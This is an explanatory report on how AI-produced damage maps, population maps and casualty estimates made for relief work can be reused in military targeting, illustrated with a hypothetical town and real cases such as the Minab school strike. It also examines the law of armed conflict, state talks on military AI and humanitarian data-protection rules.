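# AI analysis used by both aid agencies and armed forces: damage maps, population maps and casualty estimates

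## The outputs, and how relief planners and targeting staffs use them

In wars and disasters, aid agencies and armed forces need much of the same information, such as which buildings still stand, how many people remain in a district and how many have died. Analysts increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to work this out from satellite images, surveys, census tables and phone records. They produce analytic outputs, which are products made from data to inform a decision, such as maps, estimates or ranked lists. An output used to guide a food convoy can also help a military choose a target, approve a strike or judge its effects. Using an output for a purpose other than its original one is called reuse. Reuse need not do harm. For example, a commander might consult a relief agency's map to keep bombs away from a clinic.

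### Damage assessments, population maps and casualty estimates

A damage assessment estimates which buildings are damaged and how badly, so that planners can organise relief or rebuilding. Many assessments of recent wars come from the United Nations Satellite Centre, UNOSAT, whose analysts compare images of the same place from different dates and put each affected structure into one of four classes. In the Gaza Strip on 11 October 2025, UNOSAT (2025) counted 123,464 destroyed structures, 17,116 severely damaged, 33,857 moderately damaged and 23,836 possibly damaged, together about 81% of all structures in the territory.

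AI helps most where counting by hand is slow. A refugee settlement may contain tens of thousands of shelters, and an analyst can need several days to mark them all. *PulseSatellite* (Logar, Bullock and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool in which a neural network marks the shelters first. An analyst corrects the marks on some of the image tiles, the network retrains on the corrections, and the analyst decides whether the result is good enough to release. In tests, retraining raised the completion rate for camps from 77.3% to 94.7%, and 94.4% of the final marks were correct. The tool covered camps and floods, with damage assessment planned for later. *Humanitarian AI revisited* (Spencer, 2024) reports that AI was already being used to assess damage from conflicts and earthquakes, and that mapping and software firms were increasingly donating these assessments or making them public.

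A population map shows the estimated number of people in each area, often by grid square or city block. The simplest method multiplies the number of homes by the average household size. Other methods count shelters in images or follow the movement of mobile phones. Aid agencies use the results to decide how much food, water or vaccine to send where.

A casualty estimate is a figure for how many people an attack or a war has killed or injured, or is likely to. Several kinds of work go by similar names, and the advocacy group Every Casualty Counts found that this was causing "confusion and controversy". After a consultation that began in 2023, the group agreed common definitions with the UN human rights office and three other organisations, as its *Casualty recording, casualty tracking* recounts. Casualty recording documents individual deaths and injuries, or the incidents in which they happened.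 The group defines casualty tracking as a warring party's own systematic record of what its operations do to civilians. Casualty estimation in the narrow sense extrapolates from known data, usually a limited sample, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Militaries also make collateral damage estimates, which forecast how much civilian harm a strike will cause.

### One damaged town, two sequences of decisions

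Shelling has wrecked part of Velm, an imaginary town. Its north district had 2,000 buildings before the war, each with two homes. A damage map shows 400 buildings destroyed, 100 severely damaged, 300 moderately damaged and 200 possibly damaged.

An aid agency wants to know how many people need shelter. It can borrow the conversion that UNOSAT used for Gaza, which counts as damaged up to 100% of the homes in destroyed and severely damaged buildings, 50% in moderately damaged ones and 20% in possibly damaged ones. For Velm the sum is

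1,000 + 300 + 80 = 1,380 homes,

and at five people to a household, 6,900 people. AIOCP's *The Integrated National Damage Assessment System* (2026), a report on Gaza's housing, sets out a similar chain from buildings to housing units to affected population.

The agency then considers the number alongside other evidence of need. For Gaza, *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot 2 September 2026* (2026), from the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, gives both the share of structures damaged and the share of households that have soap at their shelters. For Velm, the agency has a population map showing 12,000 people still in the north district, so it plans food for 12,000 and tents for 6,900. It picks an intact school near the main road for a clinic and an undamaged warehouse for a depot, and it routes its trucks around the streets with the most rubble. Later the same assessment helps set the budget for rebuilding.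 In Gaza, the United Nations' *Final Gaza Rapid Damage and Needs Assessment* put recovery needs at $71.4 billion over ten years, $26.3 billion of it in the first eighteen months.

Suppose a force fighting for Velm obtains the same two maps. Its targeting staff, the officers who select and check what to attack, are looking for the enemy. An armed group has few places to hide vehicles or run a headquarters where most roofs are gone, so the staff notice the same school and warehouse that the agency chose because they were intact.

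Before treating an intact warehouse as a lawful target, the staff have to verify with other intelligence that it is a military objective, meaning an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. They also check it against a no-strike list of protected places. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), which sets out US doctrine, treats this list together with the lists of targets. Armed forces define "target" differently. NATO's *AJP-3.9* applies the word to any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal means to create an effect. The United States defines it more narrowly and has reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations.

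The targeting staff next estimate collateral damage. Training slides by Van Hoofstat (2017) show five levels of this estimate, the fifth of which covers casualties. In one worked example, an attack on a headquarters with a Mk-82, a 500-pound-class bomb, the estimated casualties are 250 by day and 12 by night, and the slide's conclusion is to attack only at night. For Velm, the staff could take such numbers from the population map. They would then use the same count that the agency used to plan how many people to feed when judging proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.

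If a commander approves the strike, the staff then carry out a battle damage assessment, in which they judge what the strike did to its target and whether to strike again. An updated damage map from the agency would help with that too.

### Why the purpose changes what is good enough

The agency can be wrong about many buildings and still be nearly right about the district. If 50 of the 400 "destroyed" buildings in Velm are in fact standing and lived in, the shelter estimate is too high by 500 people, about 7%, and destroyed buildings that the analyst missed elsewhere may offset part of that error. A targeting staff needs accurate information about individual buildings. If it plans a strike next to one of those 50, it may take the site for empty rubble and leave the families inside out of its forecast of harm. Similarly, Logar and colleagues reported that about one mark in eighteen was wrong,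 which met the requirements for humanitarian camp mapping but is not enough to be sure that any one roof was marked correctly.

Relief planners can also use older data if they only need a total. OCHA's *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot 29 July 2026* (2026) still gave the October 2025 damage figure of 81%. The September edition replaced it with the June 2026 figure of 82%. The total had risen by only one percentage point in eight months, though damage on a particular street could have changed a great deal. UNOSAT's housing conversion also relied on older data, from 2017.

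A strike in Iran shows the harm old data can do when the decision concerns one building. On 28 February 2026, missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. According to the law and policy forum Just Security, the building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target. A preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were likely responsible. Just Security reported that at least 165 children, teachers and parents died. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reports that Iranian authorities gave a toll of at least 175.

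Existing information would have corrected the error. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026), summarising US press reports, said that commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database. Accounts differ on how much the people who approved the target could have known. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* concluded that reviewers who did not compare old and new images had little reason to doubt the target. But three sources told CNN that the targeting platform carried repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence and that officials bypassed them for speed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In October,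 the Pentagon planned to withhold its findings until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). In all these accounts the faulty data were the military's own, so Minab is not a case of reuse. But a relief map could bring the same kind of error into a target file, because relief work tolerates older data.

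The consequences of a mistake also differ between relief planners and targeting staffs. Damage maps from satellite images miss some destroyed buildings because, as a Reuters report in Dawn noted, a collapsed building with an intact roof can look undamaged from above. The agency in Velm would therefore leave some families out of its shelter count, but it would probably discover the error when they asked for help. A targeting staff that reads the same image after a strike may decide that the bomb failed and order another, perhaps while rescuers are digging. An undercount on the population map would leave the agency short of food for a week. It could also lead a commander to approve an irreversible strike that a correct count would have ruled out.

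Errors in relief work can also be grave, and Logar and colleagues warned that in a humanitarian setting "a false positive may be detrimental to human life". But an aid agency can allow for uncertainty in its plans, as UNOSAT does when it counts a fifth of the homes in a "possibly damaged" building. A targeting staff must eventually decide whether to strike. The duty of precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify targets and spare civilians, so the staff needs checks on the individual building that a district map was never meant to provide.

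### How an output passes from one user to the other

Most directly, an agency can hand the output over itself. Under humanitarian notification, formerly called deconfliction, agencies tell the warring parties where aid sites and convoys are so that the parties do not attack them. The Velm agency would send both armies the coordinates of its clinic and depot. The system can protect people only if the attacker has the list, so the agency cannot remove the risk of misuse by keeping the list secret.

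UN bodies and private firms publish damage maps online for any relief worker to use, and an intelligence officer can download the same files without contacting the publisher or leaving a public trace.

Aid agencies and armed forces sometimes depend on the same platform or supplier. Patel and Bennett (2026) give several examples in *The 'Humanitarian Halo' When Tech Sells One Stack for Aid and War*. The software company Palantir has been a partner of the UN's World Food Programme since 2019 and also supplies Maven, a US military system that analyses battlefield data to identify possible targets. The satellite company Planet runs a disaster response programme and won a NATO contract for monitoring and intelligence in 2025. Maxar, another satellite company, received a US intelligence contract worth about $359 million in 2024. Sharing a supplier does not mean that relief data reach a targeting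 staff, since the same software may run on separate databases. But it does give an outside party some power over what an agency can see. In March 2025 the US government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to Maxar images on a government platform, and Patel and Bennett argue that aid groups relying on such channels could lose access in the same way.

Outputs can also leave an agency against its will. A government may demand data as a condition of access, and hackers or insiders may leak outputs. Officials who detain staff may also take their laptops and phones. Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Report* (2026) records 280 detentions and arrests of aid workers by state actors in 2025, a third of them in Yemen. The count does not show that any of those states was seeking data.

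### Neutrality, impartiality and independence

How an agency uses its outputs also bears on the humanitarian principles, the rules of conduct by which aid organisations justify their presence in a war. The principles grew out of the Red Cross movement, and OCHA's *Humanitarian Principles* (2023) lists four. The UN General Assembly endorsed humanity, neutrality and impartiality in resolution 46/182 of 1991 and added independence under resolution 58/114 in 2004. Humanity, the aim of relieving suffering wherever it occurs, is the purpose of the work, and the other three govern how agencies carry it out. According to the World Humanitarian Day (2023) site, neutral organisations do not take sides in hostilities or join political, racial, religious or ideological controversies; impartial ones help on the basis of need alone, starting with the most urgent cases; and independent ones keep aid autonomous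 from the political, economic and military aims of others.

The four familiar humanitarian principles differ in legal standing. Humanity and impartiality have been a formal part of the law of armed conflict since 1949, according to *Humanitarian Principles* in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. In *It's all relative*, Sharpe asks whether the four can accurately be called "the" humanitarian principles.

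Aid workers mostly travel without armed protection, and they get through checkpoints because the people with guns accept that they are no threat. If the fighters around Velm come to believe that the agency's surveyors are mapping the town for the other side, they will no longer accept that aid workers are harmless, whether or not the belief is true. Patel and Bennett make the same point about suppliers, arguing that once an agency looks like part of a security system, its staff and civilians are the first to be put in danger.

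Humanitarian Outcomes recorded 350 aid workers killed in 2025, the second-highest toll on record after 387 the year before, along with 322 wounded and 235 kidnapped. Gaza accounted for 186 of the deaths, 68% of them from aerial bombardment. Roads were the most dangerous setting, with 27% of violent incidents. Another 20% happened at offices, compounds and project sites, the kind of place agencies notify warring parties about. By August 2026 a further 84 aid workers had died, according to the International Rescue Committee's *Aid worker deaths near record high in 2025* (2026). These figures don't measure how many attacks followed from data sharing or the suspicion of it. But Humanitarian Outcomes says growing distrust of aid is one of the things that have eroded the acceptance agencies built up over decades.

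### Documented, alleged and possible reuse

A suspicion of reuse can itself endanger people, so the strength of the evidence matters. Reuse is documented when records or official findings show it, alleged when named parties assert it without proof, and possible when it is feasible but there is no public evidence of it.

Suppose a bomb destroys the Velm depot a week after the agency published its map. The reuse is documented if the strike file becomes public and cites the map. It is alleged if the mayor accuses the air force of using the map but has only the timing as evidence. It is possible if nobody has made the accusation but the map was online and detailed enough to help. The grade concerns only the use of the map, so the strike may have been unlawful in all three cases.

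Patel and Bennett are similarly careful about the World Food Programme. They write that its Palantir contract does not prove its logistics staff were secretly building "a targeting pipeline". Their evidence supports grading reuse for targeting as possible, and that grade can rise if records are released. But armed forces seldom publish their target files and have reason to withhold them, so a lack of public evidence is weak reassurance.

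## What the law of armed conflict requires when an attacker uses relief data

An officer who plans a strike using a relief agency's map has to follow the same law as one who uses the army's own drone footage. Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs wars between states. More than 170 states are parties. The United States and Israel are not, but many of the treaty's rules bind them as customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they regard them as legally required.

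### The rules and the states they bind

Articles 48, 51 and 52 of Additional Protocol I contain the rule of distinction. Under Article 48, warring parties must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because the test depends on those circumstances, old data can mislead anyone who relies on it. The school in Minab had once belonged to a naval base, but that former use could not make it a military objective in 2026.

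Article 50 of the Protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for places that normally serve civilians, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Targeting staff therefore cannot treat a house as military just because a relief map has no entry for it.

The rule of proportionality, in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage anticipated. An attack is judged by what the attacker could expect beforehand. In the 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the information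 available. A commander who ignored easily obtained population figures would struggle to meet that standard.

Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take to comply with these prohibitions. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians whom the attack may affect unless circumstances do not permit, and where several targets offer a similar advantage they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Many states read "feasible" as what is practicable at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Under Article 58, the defending side also has duties, including to avoid putting military objectives in densely populated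 areas.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Swiss-based body that promotes this law, published a study of customary rules in 2005. The first rule is distinction, and the ICRC's *Practice Relating to Rule 1* collects treaties and state practice on it. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that teaches the law of war, traces the general duty of precaution to Rule 15 of the study. *Principle of precautions*, from the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE, matches Articles 57 and 58 of Protocol I with ten customary rules. The customary rules also matter in civil wars, because Protocol I does not cover most fighting between a state and an armed group.

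The United States and Israel accept distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, but not always in the Protocol's wording. At a 2021 Sanremo round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, a speaker giving personal views, not those of the Israel Defense Forces, described wide agreement that custom requires some precautions, but said states disagree about the exact scope of the customary rule compared with Article 57. *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* (Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, Yale Law Journal, 2025) notes that the United States recognises only some of the Protocol's provisions as custom. The United States long objected to the presumption about buildings, arguing that it shifts the burden of proof from the side that controls a building to the side that knows less about it. Since 2023, however, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has required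 commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

### Whether an attacker may consult relief data

No article of Protocol I and no rule in the ICRC's study forbids an attacker to read a relief agency's map. The Hague Regulations of 1907 expressly allow armies to gather information about the enemy and the country.

The law restricts some ways of getting the data. Article 31 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids armies to coerce protected civilians, such as the residents of occupied territory, into giving information. Under Article 16 of Protocol I, an enemy force may not compel medical staff to reveal information about patients if the staff believe it would harm those patients or their families. Article 38 of the protocol forbids improper use of the red cross emblem and unauthorised use of the UN's, so soldiers may not wear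 UN vests to carry out a household survey. But an intelligence officer who downloads a published map breaks none of these rules.

The duty to verify targets gives an officer a reason to download relief data. If a map that takes five minutes to find shows 300 displaced people sheltering in a building, it is hard to argue that checking was not feasible. The army's own files may be worse, as they were for Minab. Hathaway and Revkin argue that states often know very little about how destroying a building or a power line will affect civilians. They recommend that armed forces collect better information on objects that matter to civilian life, and relief agencies already hold much of that information.

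The argument against consulting relief data is that it may endanger the people who supplied it. A population map may depend on local volunteers who count families and on residents who answer questions. If an attacker uses the map to plan a strike, these people and the agency's staff may lose the acceptance that keeps them safe. Residents may then stop answering, and the agency may blur its maps or stop publishing them, leaving relief planners and targeting staffs with less data to check against. The UN inquiry into attacks on notified sites in Syria accepted that agencies can have such fears. According to Hamza, in *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, a teaching case on the ICRC's website, the inquiry recommended that the UN notify all the warring parties of aid sites unless an agency asked it, for security reasons, to leave a party out.

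The strength of each argument depends on how the attacker uses the map. An officer who cancels a strike because the map shows a shelter exposes nobody to risk. One who uses it to find the few intact buildings in a ruined district, or to show that a street is empty, gains a military benefit from the volunteers' work and leaves them with the risk. The Protocol's text gives some support for treating these uses differently. It protects civilians in cases of doubt, and a sign that they are present can raise a doubt. A blank space on a map made for another purpose is poor evidence for removing one.

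Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks. The legal scholar Asaf Lubin has proposed that this duty covers how armed forces handle data about civilians. If so, an army that exposed an agency's informants could breach the law even if its strike was lawful. Lubin's reading fits the wording, but states have not generally adopted it.

### Why "dual-use object" is not a legal category

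Hathaway and colleagues point out that the law has no "dual-use" category, although armed forces and journalists often use the term for a building that both fighters and civilians rely on. An object that does not meet the test in Article 52 is a civilian object, and an attacker may not strike it, however useful that would be. If an object does meet the test, the attacker still has to weigh the harm to the civilians who live in it or depend on it.

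Hathaway and colleagues sort objects described as dual-use into three groups. Bridges, roads and airports serve soldiers and civilians by their nature. An apartment block may become dual-use because an armed group stores weapons in part of it. Banks, bakeries and oil wells may help sustain an armed group while the population also needs them. The United States counts some of these "war-sustaining" objects as military objectives, which other states and many lawyers dispute. Relief maps show many places from all three groups, because aid agencies need to know which bridges trucks can cross and which bakeries still have flour.

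The article's main criticism of the "dual-use" label is that it lowers the barrier to attack. Once a military has called a school dual-use, the public tends to accept its destruction on thin evidence of military use. One example is a former boarding school near Raqqa in Syria, which the US-led coalition bombed on 20 March 2017. The coalition described the target as an intelligence headquarters and weapons store under the exclusive control of the armed group ISIS. Human Rights Watch found that displaced families had lived there for years, and documented at least 40 civilian deaths, 16 of them children. Residents did report some ISIS presence. The coalition later admitted 40 civilian deaths and called the building a "militant multifunctional center". Relief data such as a list of shelters for displaced people could have made planners question whether ISIS had exclusive control.

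The term "dual-use" also appears in restrictions on relief supplies, and Hathaway and colleagues describe such restrictions on water pumps, generator parts and medical scissors. These rules control which goods enter a territory. A clinic does not become a lawful target just because it uses a listed item.

The use of a damage map by both aid agencies and armed forces does not determine the legal status of anything shown on it. If an armed force ran its targeting software on a server that also held an agency's maps, that use could make the server a military objective under Article 52. The agency's other computers would remain civilian objects.

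### Whether data is itself an "object"

Lawyers also disagree about whether the files on the server are an "object" that Article 52 protects. The question comes from cyber warfare, where an attacker may wipe a database without damaging any machine. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records that most of its experts thought data is intangible and so falls outside the ordinary meaning of the word. A minority would have protected data essential to civilian life. Israel has taken the narrower view, while France considers that civilian content such as bank and medical records is protected. The ICRC has argued that files should not lose protection because they are digital rather than paper.

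If an army deletes the register that the Velm agency uses to distribute food, it may have attacked a civilian object on the French view, but it has not on the Israeli view. Other rules could still apply. The Tallinn experts agreed, for example, that attackers must respect data that medical units need for their work, and starving civilians is unlawful whatever the method.

The dispute over whether data is an object has little bearing on an attacker who only reads or copies the register. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence, and copying a file is not violent. Targeting staffs could still consult relief maps even if every state accepted that data is an object.

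### When an analyst loses protection

Civilians who make maps keep their immunity from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance, written by the lawyer Nils Melzer, on what that means. It is not binding, but armed forces and courts often start from it. An act counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

- **Threshold of harm:** it is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that are protected from direct attack.
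- **Direct causation:** the harm is likely to follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the design of the act is to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

An analyst who publishes a damage map of the whole of Velm is still a civilian whom nobody may attack, even if a strike file later cites the map. The map's causal link to the strike is indirect, because someone else must first pick a building, gather other intelligence, choose a weapon and order the strike. There is also no belligerent nexus, because the map's purpose was to plan shelter.

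If an air force asks the same analyst which house on a street has a rocket launcher in its yard, and the analyst sends the coordinates for a strike that evening, the act meets all the conditions. The guidance treats passing tactical intelligence to attacking forces as an integral part of the attack. The analyst loses protection while preparing and sending the information and regains it afterwards. An agency that sends its clinic's coordinates so that pilots will avoid it does not meet all the conditions, because it intends no harm to either side. An analyst whom an officer tricks into providing a location, and who does not know what it is for, also stays protected under the guidance.

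Some cases fall between these examples and are harder to judge, such as an analyst on a monthly contract to tell an army which bridges are passable. Under the guidance, the answer would depend on whether each delivery was tied to a specific operation. US doctrine gives less protection to people who work with armed groups. According to Hathaway and colleagues, the Pentagon's manual treats all members of a hostile non-state armed group as targetable whatever their role, and regards some civilians who cook, clean or drive for one as "constructively part of the group". An analyst who regularly supplied such a group with maps could therefore be at greater risk of being treated as a lawful target by American forces than under the ICRC's guidance.

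### Aid workers, depots and hospitals

Relief staff have the immunity of civilians, and Article 71 of Protocol I also requires parties to respect and protect those who take part in agreed relief operations. Staff must not exceed the terms of their mission and must take account of the host party's security requirements. A government may end the mission of a worker who breaks these conditions, for example by reporting on its troops, but it may not attack the worker for doing so unless the conduct also amounts to direct participation in hostilities.

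A food depot is protected as a civilian object and loses that protection only if it meets the Article 52 test. It does not meet the test merely because fighters drive past it or control the surrounding town. If an armed group moves its ammunition into the depot, the building may become a military objective, but the attacker still has to take the staff inside into account and look for ways to spare them.

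Hospitals and other medical units have stronger protection under Articles 12 and 13. They lose it only if someone uses them to commit acts harmful to the enemy that fall outside their humanitarian function. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may act only if the warning goes unheeded. Medical units do not lose protection because they treat wounded fighters, post sentries, or have staff who carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. If a unit does lose its protection, its patients are still protected, and the rules on proportionality and precautions still apply.

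In practice, the dispute is usually about the facts. The World Health Organization had counted 686 attacks on health facilities in Gaza by early May 2025, with damage to at least 33 of its 36 hospitals, according to figures Hathaway and colleagues cite. Israel has defended its attacks by saying that Hamas used medical facilities for military purposes. In the cases the Associated Press investigated, it found that Israel had presented little or no evidence of a significant Hamas presence. A hospital's protection does not depend on whether anyone sent its coordinates to the warring parties through humanitarian notification, which exists to help them comply with duties they already have.

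### A destroyed building in an empty block

Suppose targeting officers in Velm have a tip that a mortar crew is using the cellar of a house. The relief agency's damage map marks the house and the other 19 buildings in the block as destroyed. The population map puts the block's population at zero, so the strike looks easy to approve.

The officers should first find out whether the damage map and the population map are independent. If the agency estimated the population from the number of homes and left out the destroyed ones, its count of zero adds no evidence to the damage map. The block had 20 buildings, each with two homes of five people, so 200 people lived there before the war. If the damage map is wrong about two buildings, 20 people may be living in a block that both maps show as empty. Families also shelter in cellars under collapsed buildings, and an estimate based on standing homes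 leaves them out.

They also need the dates of the images, which may be months old. People may have come back since. If the agency has opened a clinic in a repaired ground floor, the clinic may appear on a no-strike list but not on either map.

A ruined house is still a civilian object unless it meets the Article 52 test, so the label "destroyed" does not make it a lawful target. If there is doubt about whether the mortar crew is there, the house must still be presumed not to be in military use. One tip from an unknown source would leave much doubt, while drone footage of the crew carrying ammunition into the cellar would remove most of it.

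If the officers confirm the crew's position, they must estimate the civilian harm using what they now know about the block, and can no longer rely on the relief map's zero. They must consider a smaller bomb or a different hour, and they must warn civilians if the attack may affect them and circumstances permit. The time available changes how much of this is feasible. For a strike planned for the next day, they can watch the street overnight and order a new satellite image. If the mortar is firing on a crowded market, they may have only minutes, and the law allows them to check less. But until the bomb falls, they must cancel or suspend the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

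The war in Gaza has raised, on a much larger scale, the question of how far military staff may rely on statistical estimates of civilian presence when they approve strikes.

### What states have agreed on military AI

Governments have not created a separate rule for maps or estimates that AI produces. The *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), the UN General Assembly's first on the subject, affirms that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. A commander who relies on a map made by software is still bound by Article 57.

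Since then, states have mostly agreed to keep talking. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarised governments' views, and the ICRC also made a submission. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that it was the first report on the subject by a secretary-general. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, overwhelmingly backed two further resolutions that November, despite opposition from the United States and Russia. One of them led to three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

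The United States did not attend the Geneva talks on military AI. Proposals there ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Participants reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. On 30 October 2026, the UN's First Committee adopted a third resolution on military AI with the support of 171 states. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*).

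A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in 2023, where more than 50 states endorsed a call to action. But at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 80 states signed recommendations that included closer assessment of the risks (Ermert 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, ended in November 2026 with an agreement to hold more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Even a strong treaty on those weapons might not affect a human planner who reads a relief map. The EU's AI Act would not help either, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

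The ICRC has gone further than most governments. Since 2021 it has called for binding rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It has also argued that AI tools which advise commanders should support rather than replace human judgement.

As reported, none of the UN resolutions or summit texts has a rule specifically for data from aid agencies. The 2023 call to action comes closest. In it, states agreed that armed forces should collect, share and delete data for AI in ways consistent with international law, with adequate data protection from the design stage. In CIGI's *Bytes and Battles* (2024), Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research called military data "a severely underexplored issue" in these discussions. Their institute opened a forum on military AI in October 2026 and is preparing voluntary guidelines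 for companies, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Those guidelines could in principle cover firms that supply both aid agencies and armed forces.

States have come closer to addressing this problem outside the debate on AI. In 2019 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, in which governments take part, adopted a resolution on tracing missing relatives. It urged states and the Red Cross movement to ensure that nobody requests or uses personal data for purposes incompatible with the movement's humanitarian work. The resolution is not binding, and it protects only information about identifiable people, so it does not cover a map that shows just roofs and totals.

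## Humanitarian data rules for maps and estimates that name no one

Aid agencies have also written their own data rules, some of which go further than the 2019 Red Cross conference resolution and cover roof maps and totals. The rules are strictest for records of named people and much looser for damage layers and population grids.

### The main texts and whom they bind

The most detailed text is the *Handbook on data protection in humanitarian action* (Marelli, 2024), now in its third edition. The ICRC developed it with advisers from UN agencies, national data protection authorities and campaign groups such as Privacy International, according to the ICRC's *What is the handbook on data protection in humanitarian action?* The handbook is advice that nobody enforces, and organisations that follow it must still obey their own policies and any applicable law.

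*Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023) covers both personal and non-personal data. It is the second edition of guidance from the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), the forum in which UN agencies, the Red Cross movement and groups of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) coordinate relief. The guidance is for every organisation involved in relief, including governments and private contractors, but IASC states that its principles are not a compliance standard. If they conflict with the law or an organisation's internal policy, the law or policy prevails.

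OCHA agreed its own data responsibility guidelines in 2021 and revised them in January 2025. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Revised OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines*, they set a minimum standard for the whole office and explain how it should apply the IASC guidance and the UN Secretariat's 2024 privacy policy. They cover data that OCHA manages and data that other organisations manage in activities OCHA coordinates, such as joint needs assessments. OCHA can hold its own staff to them but has no comparable power over NGO staff.

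OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data counts 21 countries with humanitarian response plans where aid organisations have adopted at least one of IASC's recommended actions. The most common is an information sharing protocol, in which the agencies in a country agree which data are sensitive and who may receive them.

Outside enforcement depends on the type of organisation. An NGO is usually subject to the data protection law of the countries where it is based or works, so a regulator may be able to investigate and fine it. UN agencies have legal immunity from national jurisdiction. *Basic Principles of Data Protection*, a chapter of the handbook, describes such international organisations as their own "jurisdiction", with their own rules and monitoring. A refugee whose records a UN agency mishandles can complain to the agency but normally cannot take it to a national court or regulator.

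The same immunities can protect refugees, because they also legally bar governments from seizing the UN's files or obtaining them by court order. A local NGO with the same records has no such protection.

### An army asks for the agency's data

Suppose the army that controls Velm asks the relief agency for all its data on the north district, saying it wants to plan an evacuation. The agency has a register of the 2,400 households it feeds, with names, identity numbers, phone numbers and addresses. It also has the damage map and the population map.

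Purpose limitation means that an organisation may not use personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. Under the handbook, an agency deciding whether a new purpose is compatible should consider its link to the original purpose, what people could reasonably have expected when they gave the data, the nature of the data, the consequences for those people and the safeguards available. Residents of Velm gave their details to get food, and using a food register to plan medical care would normally be compatible.

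The agency should refuse to give the army in Velm the food register, because the army could search it for relatives of enemy fighters. The army could argue that an evacuation saves lives, and the handbook allows further uses that are necessary and proportionate to protect lives or public security, but only after a case-by-case assessment. Even a humanitarian use is ruled out if the risks to the people concerned outweigh the benefits. In one of the handbook's examples, an organisation that collected data to trace a missing person considers giving the data to the authorities so that they will investigate a possible violation of the law. That use may be incompatible with the original purpose because it could harm the people in the file.

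Under the rule of minimisation, an organisation should process only the personal data its purpose requires. An evacuation plan needs the number of people in each block and the number who cannot walk, but not their names, so the agency could send a table of totals instead. The handbook treats this kind of aggregation as one way to make a further use compatible with the original purpose.

The table protects individual privacy, but the army still learns from it which blocks are crowded and which are nearly empty. Its targeting staff could use those figures in a collateral damage estimate.

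Before sending the table, the agency should therefore carry out an impact assessment. The standard procedure in data protection law, the data protection impact assessment, covers personal data. IASC recommends a broader assessment for every activity that involves sensitive data, personal or not, and tells agencies to redesign or stop the activity if the foreseeable harms outweigh the benefits. In Velm the agency would ask who else might receive the table, what would happen if the front line moved, and whether people would be free to stay. It would also have to consider the harm from refusing to send the table, since the army could close the road that brings in food for 12,000 people.

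If the agency decides to share the table, IASC recommends a data sharing agreement. The agreement could restrict the table to evacuation planning, forbid the army to pass it on and set a date for deletion. But the agency could not inspect the army's computers, and it might never learn of a breach. Contracts that forbid commercial suppliers to reuse data, such as the World Food Programme's with Palantir, also depend on some way to check compliance.

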